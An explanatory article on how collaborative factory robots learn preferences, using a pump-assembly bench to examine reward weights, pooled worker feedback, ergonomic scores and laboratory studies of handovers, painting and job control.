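# Whose preferences a factory robot should learn: workers, supervisors or owners

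## The robot, the people around it and what each wants

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot that shares a workspace with people without a safety fence between them. Most cobots repeat movements programmed in advance. Researchers have also built cobots that learn from the choices, corrections or body signals of the person beside them how fast to move or where to hold out a part. Such a robot could learn from the worker at the bench, the supervisor who answers for the day's output or the owners who paid for the machine, and these people do not all want the same things from it.

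A firm that assembles small pumps might use a cobot arm at the bench. The arm picks four parts from a tray and hands them one at a time to a worker, who fits them together and drives the screws. The firm can change how fast the arm moves, how long it waits between parts, where it holds out each part, and in what order the parts come. Even small changes to these settings can matter to the worker. At 450 pumps a shift, the worker takes 1,800 parts from the arm, so a handover point ten centimetres too far away means 1,800 longer reaches.

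### From fixed program to learned reward

Traditionally, a cage keeps people away from an industrial robot. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) draws on interviews with managers, engineers and research directors at nine European robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers. It describes replacing the cage with sensors that stop the arm when it touches someone, a cap on the arm's force, or devices such as light curtains that detect a person coming near. A safety standard, ISO/TS 15066, limits the arm's speed and force. These measures slow the robot down. A maker of power tools and large appliances told the interviewers that "collaborative robotics is slow-motion robotics", though the same firm also saw jobs where a robot could usefully help a worker. At the pump bench, then, safety rules set a maximum speed regardless of anyone's preferences, and the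 disagreement is over how the robot should work within that limit.

Cobots are also easy to set up. A person can program some models by taking hold of the arm and guiding it through the movement, according to *How robots work alongside humans*, a summary of a position paper by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's world association. The IFR recommends cobots to firms without engineering experts. So the pump worker could, in principle, move the handover point without calling anybody, if the firm allows it.

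The simplest way to run the arm is with a fixed program, a list of positions that it visits in order. Most robot handling in factories still works like this, and such scripts fail easily when the surroundings change (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*). A fixed program doesn't represent anyone's preferences explicitly; someone typed in a speed, and the arm moves at that speed.

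A learning robot works differently. An engineer gives it a reward, a number that it tries to make as large as possible, and the software tries out many movements, often in simulation, and keeps the ones that raise the number. For the pump bench the engineer might write:

reward = −T − w × E

Here T is the cycle time, the time in seconds to finish one pump, and E is an ergonomic score for the strain of a posture. A common one, RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment), runs from 1 for a harmless posture to 7 for one that needs changing at once. The weight w is the number of seconds that one point of strain is worth.

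Suppose the arm has two settings. The fast one holds parts out near the tray, and a pump takes 56 seconds at a strain score of 5. The gentle one brings each part to the worker's elbow height, which takes longer under the speed limit, and a pump takes 60 seconds at a strain score of 3. With w at 1, the formula gives −61 for the fast setting and −63 for the gentle one, so the robot chooses the fast setting. With w at 3, the figures are −71 and −69, so it chooses the gentle one. The two tie when w is 2. Over seven and a half hours of work, the fast setting yields about 482 pumps and the gentle one 450. These numbers are invented, but any engineer who writes such a formula has to pick a w, and that choice determines how much output the robot will give up to reduce strain on the worker's shoulder.

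Robots' reward functions are usually written by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that learn by trial and error, associates the field's mature solutions with engineered reward functions that are dense, meaning they give the robot feedback throughout a movement and not only at the end.

With a learned reward, the software estimates w from what people do, so nobody has to type it in. If the worker always picks the gentle setting, the best estimate of w is above 2. If the software learns from the supervisor instead, and the supervisor keeps picking the fast setting, the estimate is below 2. The same algorithm therefore moves the arm differently depending on whose choices it learns from. Whoever supplies the data decides what strain is worth, and may not know that they are deciding it.

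The formula also has no term for the worker's freedom to take the parts in a different order, or to stop the arm for a minute to sort out a bad screw. That freedom is harder to measure than time or posture, but if the reward leaves it out, it has no effect on what the robot does.

### Strain, pace and job control

Strain, pace and job control are in dispute at the bench. Strain is the load the work puts on the body and on attention through posture, force, repetition and stress. Pace is how quickly work arrives and how long the worker has for each pump. Job control is the worker's freedom to decide when, how and in what order to do the work. The three affect one another. For example, an arm that waits until the worker reaches for the next part gives the worker control over pace and probably lowers strain.

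More comfort doesn't always mean fewer pumps, either. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) covers 80 studies of robots that adapt to individual workers. In one, researchers measured stress with an electrocardiogram during a shared assembly task and matched the robot's speed to the person's. Production stayed high and stress fell. In a second experiment, adjusting the robot to both stress and pace kept productivity good, with less stress than leaving its speed unchanged or matching only the person's speed. In cases like these, workers, supervisors and owners have little to disagree about. Conflict starts once the firm has made the improvements that harm no one, and producing another pump per hour means more strain on a worker or less profit for the owner.

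### What workers, supervisors and owners want

Workers usually want less strain, a pace they can keep up and some say over how they do the job, but their individual needs differ. A handover height that suits someone 1.90 metres tall is wrong for someone 1.60 metres tall, and if they work different shifts, a compromise between the two heights may suit neither. Fant-Male and Pieters distinguish differences between people, such as body size, age, disability and language, from changes within one person, such as fatigue, stress and growing skill. They argue that researchers often design for a generic human when they should design for the particular user.

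Their review gives some idea of how much workers' preferences can differ. When researchers let a robot's speed and distance vary with the user's trust, people with experience of such robots were happy to adjust the settings themselves, while novices preferred to leave them to the system. In a polishing task, women perceived a performance benefit from high rather than low automation, but men did not. People also find a cobot more stressful when they first approach and program it than they do later, so a preference the robot learns in a worker's first week may be out of date by the third month.

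Fant-Male and Pieters also report that in a large share of the studies, the robot adapts to the worker's performance (speed and experience) or fatigue, often to divide tasks efficiently. In one study, the robot adjusts its timing to the worker's proficiency to balance the assembly line. This personalises the robot to the worker, but for the supervisor's purpose. A robot with an accurate model of how fast someone can work could be called "adaptive" whether it used the model to ease that person's workload or to send parts faster.

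The supervisor, a line manager or production engineer who sets targets and configures the cell, mostly wants the bench to be predictable. If it makes 482 pumps one day and 430 the next, the stations after it have a queue or nothing to do. Kim and colleagues, who installed a learning robot on a working production line, list the constraints there as throughput, little room for trial runs and data collection, and the safety of the people nearby. The robot also needs upkeep. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) lists incompatible drivers, lighting that needs calibration on site and sensors that lose synchronization. Someone on the shop floor has to deal with these problems during production hours. A supervisor could reasonably prefer a robot that never changes to one that improves by experiment.

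Owners, meaning the firm's proprietors and the top managers who act for them, want a return. The bench can provide one by producing more pumps per hour, cutting labour costs or saving the floor space a cage would take up. In RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026), Alex Shikany of the Association for Advancing Automation, a North American trade group, says manufacturers turn to automation to cope with labour shortages, manage the return of production from abroad and raise productivity. Labour shortages also give owners their own reason to care about workers' comfort, because people who leave are hard to replace. In *Achieving Meaningful Collaboration*, Mol, Peternel and colleagues (2025) start from labour shortages and an ageing population, and treat worker wellbeing and an attractive job as priorities in developing a cobot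 for aircraft engine repair.

Supervisors and owners can want different things from the robot, so it would be a mistake to group them as "management". Supervisors are employees too, with bosses and targets they did not choose. A supervisor with a weekly target has a reason to run the fast setting until Friday, while an owner who will bear part of the cost of an injured shoulder, or of recruiting a replacement, has a reason not to. Head office may also demand a cheaper pump while a supervisor who has to face the same six people every morning quietly leaves the arm on its gentle setting.

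### Preferences and interests

A preference is what someone chooses or would choose, while an interest is what is good for that person. The two often coincide, but a robot that learns from behaviour observes only people's choices.

Suppose the pump worker gets into the habit of leaning forward to grab each part before the arm has finished moving. This saves a second each time, which adds up to a short break at the end of the hour. A robot that learns from this will start holding parts further out, where the worker seems to want them. Two years later the worker has a bad shoulder, which the robot helped to cause even though it estimated the worker's preference correctly.

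People make such choices because they save a second now, while any injury would come later, if at all. The worker may also be leaning forward to meet a target posted on the wall, in which case the behaviour reflects the supervisor's preference as much as the worker's own. Software that records only the reach cannot distinguish between the two preferences.

In the polishing experiments that Fant-Male and Pieters review, a high level of robot help let people recover from fatigue but made them less aware of their surroundings. A tired worker who asks for more help gets the rest but may be less attentive while next to a moving arm.

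The robot could use a direct measure of the worker's interest, such as an ergonomic score or a heart signal, instead of learning preferences. A posture score can catch a bad reach that the worker has stopped noticing. But posture is only one part of what is good for a person, and the heart-signal study warned that stress is subjective, so objective measures miss some of it. Letting other people define the worker's interest is also dangerous. A supervisor who overrides a worker's chosen setting "for your own good" may be right that the new one is better for the worker's shoulder, but may also like it because it is faster.

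What the other parties ask for can also be a poor guide to their interests, just as the worker's reach is a poor guide to the worker's interests. An owner, for example, may prefer the 56-second cycle but lose money on it once sick leave and turnover are counted.

### How far learning robots have reached the factory

Factories were operating about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. They installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026. There are 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide and 1,066 in South Korea, the highest ratio of any country, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026).

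Cobots are a small part of this, roughly one new robot in ten worldwide. Suppliers shipped about 57,000 in 2025, up 14.5%, and 54.7% of shipments were in China, according to the market research firm Interact Analysis (2026), in *Strong 17.3% Growth Forecast for Collaborative Robot Shipments from 2025-30*. In North America, by the trade group's count, firms ordered 7,212 cobots that year, 19.6% of all robot orders. The global estimates differ. IFR put cobots at 10.5% of the 541,302 robots installed in 2023, or about 57,000, and then reported 12% growth for 2024 in *World Robotics 2025* (2025). That implies about 64,000 in 2024, while Interact Analysis's numbers imply about 50,000. Presumably the two define "cobot" differently, and cobots are getting harder to distinguish from other robots as makers sell heavier models for traditional industrial jobs.

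Far fewer cobots than that work directly with a person. IFR notes that firms use many cobots in set-ups with no direct interaction. None of these counts measures how many cobots adapt to anyone.

Robots that learn have begun to appear on production lines. The system that Kim and colleagues deployed on an electric-motor line inserts and solders power cables with clearances of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, a job people previously did by hand. It needed less than 20 minutes of real-world data per task. In November 2025 the Shanghai company AgiBot announced robots that learn by trial and error on a pilot line at the manufacturer Longcheer Technology. AgiBot calls this the first industrial use of such learning on real machines and says the robots pick up new skills within tens of minutes (Payne 2025, *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*). Stevens (2026) reports in *Data centers to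 factory floors* that Walden Robotics builds factory robots that keep learning after installation and can call for help. Humanoid robots get more attention, but Wang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot production surges* that only about a tenth of the more than 20,000 produced in 2025 went into real-world use.

The motor-line robot learned to handle cable for soldering, not how the worker who carries the finished motor to the next stage likes to receive it. AgiBot's pilot is also about acquiring production skills quickly. Learning a task is separate from learning a person's preferences, and it is well ahead. But if a robot like Walden's learns from the answers to its calls for help, whoever answers is teaching it, whether or not the firm has thought about who that should be.

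Most cobots that adapt to the person beside them are still laboratory systems. Kim and colleagues describe learning-based control in general as mostly limited to laboratory demonstrations, and Tang and colleagues place human-robot interaction among the less mature areas of robot learning. Even for cobots that only use AI to inspect products, *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* found few published accounts of problems on real lines, because firms usually keep these accounts in internal reports. At the end of 2026, a pump bench where the arm learns from its worker is more likely to be found in a university than in a factory.

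## How a robot learns what a worker prefers

A robot infers a worker's preferences from the worker's behaviour because it can't observe them directly. The evidence may be a choice between two movements, a push on the robot's arm, a demonstration, or how the worker moves during a handover. Interpreting each kind of evidence requires an assumption about how preferences affect behaviour, and if that assumption is wrong, the robot learns the wrong preferences.

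### From choices to a reward

Choices are the easiest evidence to collect. The arm hands over one part on the fast setting and the next on the gentle one, and the worker presses a button to pick the better handover. People don't answer such questions consistently, because their attention wanders or the movements feel almost the same. The software therefore models each answer as partly random, with answers becoming more consistent as the difference between the options grows.

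The standard formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every option a score R, and sets the probability that the person picks option a over option b at

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 raises it to about 73%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. To fit the model, the software finds the scores that make the recorded answers most probable, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes. For a single pair of options, if the worker picks the gentle handover in 8 of 10 comparisons, the best estimate of the probability is 0.8, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the score gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

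With only ten answers, the usual 95% interval around the estimate of 1.39 runs from about −0.2 to 2.9, so the worker might have no preference. With 32 gentle choices out of 40, the estimate stays the same but the interval narrows to 0.6–2.2.

The weight w from the pump bench formula is the number of seconds that one point of strain is worth. To calculate it from the gap, the software needs to know how much the worker cares about a second. Suppose the worker also compares two settings that cause equal strain, one of them 4 seconds quicker per pump, and picks the quicker one 8 times in 10. Then saving 4 seconds is worth 1.39 to this worker. The gentle setting beats the fast one by the same 1.39, so its overall advantage is worth 4 seconds. But it also takes 4 seconds longer, 60 against 56, so the reduction in strain must be worth 8 seconds. The strain scores differ by 2 points, so w is 4.

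From the handover comparisons alone, the model estimates how strong a preference is by how consistently the worker chooses it. A worker with a sore shoulder and a worker with a mild but steady preference for slow handovers might both choose the gentle setting 8 times in 10. The model would assign both a gap of 1.39, even though the worker with the sore shoulder has much more at stake.

The model also assumes that a single score can represent what someone wants, which isn't always true. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on how language models learn from human choices, points out that people's preferences can be circular when different attributes decide different comparisons. A worker might prefer a close handover to a slow one because of the reach, a slow one to a quiet one because of the pace, and a quiet one to a close one because of the noise near the ear. No set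 of scores can match all three preferences at once.

Real handovers vary in more ways than speed and strain. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe each movement by a list of features and model the person's reward as a weighted sum of them. People rank several movements at a time, and the software treats each ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best of the set, then the best of what remains, and so on. After each ranking, it updates its estimate of the weights.

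The choice of movements to show also matters. If they look alike, people rank them almost at random. One common method picks the set whose ranking would give the software the most information. The software learns most from movements it can't yet rank, but as its estimate of the person's preferences improves, these are increasingly movements the person doesn't much like, so the person sees no improvement. Dennler and colleagues instead drew distinct movements from a region that shifts towards whatever the person has ranked highly. In simulations with 32 features, their method recovered the simulated person's weights better than the common method did (an average agreement of 0.52 against 0.37, where 1 is perfect). With only four features the common method did better, 0.93 to 0.88, but Dennler's method showed better movements along the way at every number of features tested. On a factory floor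 that could matter more than a small loss of accuracy, since a worker who keeps getting bad handovers while the robot learns will probably stop ranking them.

### When two workers teach one robot

Suppose the worker who picked the gentle handover 8 times in 10 is on the early shift, and a colleague on the late shift picks the fast one 8 times in 10. If the software pools their answers, the gentle setting wins 10 of 20 comparisons and the reward gap is 0. The fitted model then predicts that each worker picks each setting half the time, which is wrong for both. If both workers give a second of handover time the same weight, w is 4 for the early worker, 0 for the late worker and 2 for the pooled data. When w is 2, the settings have equal reward, so the arm can't use the reward to choose between them.

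The result also depends on how many answers each worker gives. If the early worker gives 30 answers and the late worker 10, the gentle setting wins 24 + 2 = 26 of 40, and the gap is ln(26/14), or about 0.62. The arm then uses the gentle setting on both shifts. If the late worker gives 30 answers and the early worker 10, it uses the fast setting on both. In each case one worker counts three times as much as the other without anyone having decided it, possibly because of which shift the engineer was there to collect data.

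Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the software isn't given. One example is who gave the answer, and another could be the day of the week, if workers want a slower arm on Fridays. They proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such data amounts to holding an election under the Borda count voting rule, and that people can gain by misreporting what they want. At the bench, the late worker could pull the pooled estimate towards the fast setting by choosing it 10 times out of 10 instead of 8.

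Averages can hide a lot of disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports on a set of 10,461 comparisons of language model answers, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, and the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time, yet both groups ranked the six models in the same overall order. This evidence is about text, not handovers, but two factory shifts might similarly agree on which of six arm settings is best overall and still want different ones for the heavy pump housing.

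Once the answers are pooled anonymously, collecting more of the same data may not help. A 10–10 split could come from two workers with opposite tastes or from two who don't care. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that comparisons of two options can't recover the separate preferences in a mixed group, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the software estimate a spread of possible scores for each option. A wide spread is a sign that something the software has no data on, perhaps who is answering, is changing the answers.

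A firm could also record who gave each answer and fit a separate reward for each worker. If only one worker uses the arm per shift, this solves the problem, because the arm can switch settings at the shift change. But the firm then keeps a file on each worker's speed and comfort, which data protection law restricts. And if both workers stand at the bench at once, the arm can still run at only one speed, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining their preferences.

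### Corrections and demonstrations

A worker with a pump to finish has little time to compare handovers, but may well push the robot's arm out of the way. Robotics researchers call it a correction when a person interrupts a movement and changes it. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turns corrections into the same kind of data as choices. The person evidently preferred the corrected movement to the one the robot had planned, so the pair counts as one comparison. This doesn't assume that the correction was ideal, since someone who pushes the arm aside in a hurry shows only that they prefer the new position to the old one.

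A robot can also learn from the timing of a correction. Wang assumed that the person finds the robot's behaviour steadily worse until they step in, so each moment before the interruption counts as better than the next. The data were 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Comparing the corrected and planned movements at 30 points located the intended target with an error of 0.07 on the study's measure, against 0.70 when the movements were compared as wholes. Using the moments before the interruption was better for predicting when someone would step in, to within about a second on average. Both methods worked about as well on people whose corrections had not been used to train the software.

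That last result is encouraging for a firm that wants one model for many workers, but it may not hold for comfort. The researchers scored the software on whether it found the task's target, which didn't depend on anyone's taste. They also didn't use the learned values to control a robot. In a factory, stopping the arm takes time, so a worker who is behind on the day's pumps may put up with a bad handover. Software that treats silence as approval would then record the handover as fine.

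In a demonstration, the person shows the robot the whole movement by guiding its arm or steering it remotely. This is a quick way to teach a new task. The robot can copy the movement, or the software can look for a reward that would make that movement a good choice. But people demonstrate what they can do with a robot arm, which isn't always what they want it to do. A demonstration also comes from one person, and everyone else at the bench then works with that person's movement.

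Robots can also learn from ordinary work, without a separate teaching session. In one study that Fant-Male and Pieters review, a robot learned the worker's preferences while deciding when to fetch parts, clear the workspace or hold something steady. In another, a robot learned the order in which a person liked to do the steps and changed its own order to match. The pump bench formula left out this sort of freedom, and the robot could learn the person's preferred order only because the researchers had built it to be able to change its own.

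### A painting robot that asks for better or worse

*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives* (Cella, Ristic and colleagues, 2026) applied preference learning to a factory job, spray painting. A cobot held a curved workpiece of about one square metre while a person painted it. A camera tracked the angle of the painter's hand, and the cobot turned the workpiece to match, so the painter didn't have to reach around it.

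Three settings controlled the arm: the length of a painting pass (from 10 to 50 seconds), how strongly the arm responded to the hand, and how far it magnified the hand's rotation (up to one and a half times). The researchers found each person's best combination through preference-based optimisation. The person painted with one combination, then with another, and said whether the latest was better than, as good as or worse than the best so far. The software used these answers to draw a smooth surface over all possible combinations, low where the person seemed satisfied and high elsewhere. It chose the next trial by looking for a low point while favouring unexplored regions. The first six trials spread across the whole range, and the search then continued up to the fifteenth.

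Fifteen master's and PhD students took part, eight men and seven women with an average age of 25. Each spent about an hour on the experiment, much of it setting up and cleaning, and used food colouring instead of paint. For comparison, each also painted the piece while the robot held it still.

With their chosen settings, all 15 participants moved their hand over a narrower range from side to side, with reductions of 29% to 73%. The up-and-down range shrank by about 31% on average. It grew for two people, but they no longer raised their hand above the shoulder. The procedure couldn't fully ensure a comfortable height for one participant. Ratings of comfort and of the robot's help rose over the session and ended close to the maximum.

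Most of this improvement could come simply from having a robot turn the workpiece. The study compared a moving robot tuned to each person with a robot that stood still, not with a moving robot that used one sensible setting for everyone. The students also had 15 rounds of practice by the end, which would make anyone work more smoothly and probably feel more satisfied. So the experiment shows that people can tune a cobot this way in an hour and like the result, but not how much the personal tuning added.

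The settings people chose are better evidence that tuning matters. People of similar height tended to choose similar values, but the time for one pass over the same piece of work ranged from about 14 seconds to about 50. No average would suit the people at both ends of that range, and the difference is too large for a supervisor to ignore.

Fifty seconds was also the slowest pass that the researchers allowed, so someone who ended up there may have wanted a minute. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 studies of trial-by-trial tuning on real machines in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, and note that engineers often use their own expertise to choose the settings and the range of the search. In the painting study, the researchers had also taught the arm its basic path in advance, a C-shaped sweep that was the same for everyone. The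 students' preferences decided three numbers within limits the researchers had set. A firm using such a system could truthfully tell its workers that the robot follows their preferences, even if the firm had ruled out the pace they would have picked.

### Strain as a measured term

A robot can also measure strain without asking anybody. RULA, the posture score in the pump bench formula, started as a worksheet. An assessor watches someone work, reads the joint angles, looks up the points for each and combines them into one number. REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment) does the same for the whole body. A camera on the robot or a suit with motion sensors on the worker can supply the angles many times a second.

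Worksheets of this kind are hard for a robot to use because their scores change in steps. In the worksheet that *Postural Virtual Fixtures for Ergonomic Physical Interactions with Supernumerary Robotic Bodies* (2026) builds on, any elbow angle from 80 to 120 degrees counts as comfortable. A planner that improves posture a little at a time gets no guidance while the score stays flat. In *Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the steps with a measure of how far the person's joints are from the nearest comfortable posture, with a weight for each joint. Because this distance changes smoothly, the robot can work out which small movement would help and gently guide the person's arms that way. Compared with a robot that moved straight from point to point, this cut average ergonomic scores by up to 10.31% in a drilling task and 5.60% when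 the person and robot carried something together. It also lowered activity in key muscle groups.

Someone also has to decide how to combine the joint scores. *Postural Virtual Fixtures* multiplies its scores, each between 0 and 1, so that one dangerous joint brings the total to zero. *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization* (2025), which uses a modified REBA for two-handed carrying, adds the scores for shoulders and elbows. If a worker's elbow and shoulder both score 0.9 but the back scores 0, multiplying gives 0 and averaging gives 0.6. A robot that multiplies would put straightening the back ahead of almost everything else, while one that averages might leave the back bent to reduce strain on the elbow slightly.

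Even the worksheet can be changed. It counts a trunk posture as comfortable only when the worker is fully upright, but *Postural Virtual Fixtures* widens that range so that the score changes smoothly. That is a reasonable engineering decision, but it also affects how far a worker may lean before the robot reacts.

A posture score, unlike a preference, doesn't depend on who answers more often, and workers can't shift it by exaggerating on a questionnaire. But it reflects what ergonomists consider good for bodies in general, and a particular worker may have an old wrist injury that the score's weights don't account for.

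### A reward that includes the robot's costs

*Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2023) combines the person's comfort and the robot's effort in one reward. The idea comes from research on how people work together. Someone passing a friend a cup usually picks a movement that is easy for the pair of them, even if another would be slightly easier for one of them. Psychologists call this acting coefficiently. The researchers also worried that a robot trained only to improve the person's posture might make long, strange movements that people find unsettling.

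The robot's reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1. The cognitive comfort score is higher when the person reacts quickly and keeps looking towards the object. The physical comfort score depends on how far the person's wrist and elbow are from the limits of their range of motion at the worst moment of the handover, a measure inspired by RULA and REBA. The third score is the energy the robot saves compared with its most energy-intensive movement.

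A robot arm handed a mug to each of 12 people 50 times, and they placed it under a coffee machine. None of them had worked with such an arm before. The arm could turn the mug's handle to three angles, stop at two distances (30 or 45 centimetres) and take 5 or 8 seconds, giving 12 combinations. The software tried each combination once, then mostly repeated those with the highest average reward while still testing others whose reward was uncertain. It did not ask people what they liked. Afterwards, the participants named their favourite settings, and the researchers compared these with what the robot had learned.

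The robot had found the preferred handle angle for 7 of the 12 people, the preferred distance for 9 and the preferred speed for 9. Guessing would have matched about 4, 6 and 6. The signals therefore carried information about preferences, but the robot still chose the wrong one of two speeds for a quarter of the people. Participants rated how well the robot's final behaviour met their preferences at 3.58 out of 5 on average.

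Two of the failures are especially relevant to factories. Subject 12 concentrated hard and performed the movement the same way every time, even when the handover was far from what she wanted. Her comfort scores barely changed between settings, so only the robot's energy use drove the learning. An experienced assembler might do the same, since the job's skills include taking a badly placed component without slowing down. The better the worker copes, the more the robot would optimise for its own energy use. Subject 2 had the opposite problem. Predictable robot movements allowed him to let his attention wander, and the software counted this against the movements that suited him.

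The weights matter even when the measurements are right. Take two handovers with these invented scores:

| | Cognitive comfort | Physical comfort | Robot energy saving | Equal weights | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Action B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, which look neutral, the robot chooses B because it saves more energy, although A is better for the person on both comfort scores. With weights of 0.4 for each comfort score and 0.2 for energy saving, the robot chooses A. If the two comfort scores are weighted equally, the choice switches when the weight on energy saving is about 0.29, a little below the one third used in the study.

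Lagomarsino and colleagues asked participants which scores should matter more. The average weights were 0.33 for cognitive comfort, 0.26 for physical comfort and 0.41 for the robot's energy. With those weights, the robot would also choose B. It would be surprising if people cared more about a robot's energy use than about their own physical comfort, and the questionnaire suggests another explanation. It described the robot's side as "the appropriateness and fluency of robot motion", so participants may have favoured a smooth handover and had their answers counted as support for saving energy. They also took only 50 mugs, roughly one every 20 seconds, in a single session, so the study didn't test how much they would value physical comfort after a year of this work.

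### Who took part in the experiments

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers studies in which robots learned from people's feedback and researchers measured effects on both the robot and the person. The reviewers screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and included 20. Of the applications they list, three are in industry and seven in assistance and care. Most of the experiments were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the few larger ones did not use people from the intended user groups. Researchers often measured satisfaction and mental load, but only one study measured trust and only one measured how safe people felt.

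The same team then tested who should start the feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates in a workshop while a humanoid robot carried the crates. They could give the robot a thumbs up or down to rate whether it kept enough distance. For 21 of them, a question popped up after every third crate that the robot delivered to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened the question whenever they liked.

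People who got the pop-up gave 9.2 answers on average, against 5.2 for those who chose their own moment, with no clear difference in mental load. But 93% of the pop-up group's answers were positive, compared with 78% in the other group. Answers that people started themselves also matched much better how safe they later said they had felt. This fits the earlier point about corrections, that the moment when someone speaks up is itself informative. However, the pop-up was at a disadvantage because it appeared just after the robot had finished a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. The robot also always stopped before a collision, so it was technically true every time that the distance was "sufficient".

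In a factory with several workers, self-started feedback has a drawback that the experiment didn't examine. The number of answers varied much more between people who chose when to give them (a standard deviation of 2.4, against 0.8 with the pop-up). Another four people finished the session without giving any feedback, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. If a firm pooled such answers, it would get better information from each one but give more weight to whoever speaks up most, as in the case of the 30 answers and the 10. Workers who never press the button would have no influence on the arm. The firm could count each person equally instead of each answer, but it still wouldn't know what the silent workers want.

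The participants in these experiments were also not much like factory workers. Coroiu and colleagues recruited at their own research institute, the painters were students, and the people who took the mugs were 26 on average. Such participants are adequate for showing that an algorithm works, but it could learn very different preferences from a 55-year-old with a bad knee who has built pumps for twenty years.

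The sessions were also short. At the pump bench, where a worker takes 1,800 parts a shift, 50 handovers take less than 13 minutes. After 13 minutes, people can say whether a handover feels awkward, but not whether it will cause pain after months of work. The samples were too small to show how common the failures are. Two of the 12 people in the mug study gave misleading signals, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%.

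Factory workers would also have reasons to answer differently. The students could choose a 50-second pass without losing pay or making a colleague wait, and no boss could see their answers. A worker who suspects that the supervisor will take a preference for the slow setting as a sign of slow work may choose the fast one and not mention the shoulder. Laboratory experiments with volunteers can't measure how often that would happen.

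Fant-Male and Pieters call for tests on a broad range of representative participants, designed with experts in biomechanics and psychology. They also raise a concern that better samples wouldn't remove. If managers rely on the technology to account for each worker's needs, employees may lose some of their individuality, because the system has already assessed what they can do and everyone assumes the assessment is right. At the pump bench, a supervisor might once have noticed that someone was having a bad day and slowed the arm down. With a learned model in place, the supervisor may assume that the arm has already slowed down.

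## Who sets the pace and who controls the work

At the pump bench, the gentle setting adds four seconds to each pump, so the firm gives up some output for the worker's comfort. Researchers in several laboratories have tested how often this trade-off occurs. They varied how soon a cobot starts its next step, who decides when it starts and who may change its settings, then measured how people felt and how much they got done. Control over timing usually made the work feel easier, and in some experiments people with more control also worked faster. People liked slower robots less than one might expect.

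### More control or a slower robot

In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023) tested giving a person control separately from slowing the robot down. Twenty people, 14 with jobs and six students, filled boards with coloured tiles next to a two-armed cobot. Each board had a row of six slots for the person and another for the robot, and facing tiles had to match. Before placing a tile, the person counted small T-shaped marks on its back, which made the person's job slower than the robot's.

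When the person led, they filled their slots in any order and the robot placed matching tiles opposite. When the robot led, it chose the slot and the colour, and the person had to match them. A fast robot worked one tile ahead, so its next tile was always there. A slow robot waited for the person to place a tile before continuing. The arm moved at the same speed throughout, and only when it started moving changed.

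Letting the person lead made the work both easier and faster than having the fast robot lead. People rated all five kinds of workload lower (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration), and they placed a tile every 6.8 seconds instead of every 7.5. The slow robot also reduced mental demand and time pressure compared with the fast one, but each tile took 8.5 seconds.

Working faster didn't produce more boards, because the researchers fixed the time for each board at 90 seconds and anyone who finished early waited. Six tiles take about 41 seconds at the quickest rate and 51 at the slowest. That difference would matter to a factory, but people might not keep up the quicker rate if finishing early meant starting another board instead of resting.

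The five ratings are also not separate findings, because answers on this questionnaire tend to move together, as van Dijk and colleagues note. Physical demand fell, for example, although people handled the tiles in the same way. With a strict correction for testing five ratings at once, only the drops in mental demand and time pressure would remain significant. When people led, they could also ignore the robot because the board showed them the colours, but when the robot led they had to watch what it did. Some of the benefit of leading may have come from not having to watch a machine. If so, a pump maker could get part of that benefit by having the arm fill a small tray from which the worker takes parts when ready.

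The results fit the demand-control model, which Robert Karasek published in 1979. In this model, strain depends on the balance between a job's demands and the worker's freedom to decide how to meet them, which Karasek called decision latitude. Two workers might give the firm the same 480 pumps a shift, but the model predicts less strain for one who can build a few ahead and then stop for a minute than for one who has to take each part when the arm delivers it.

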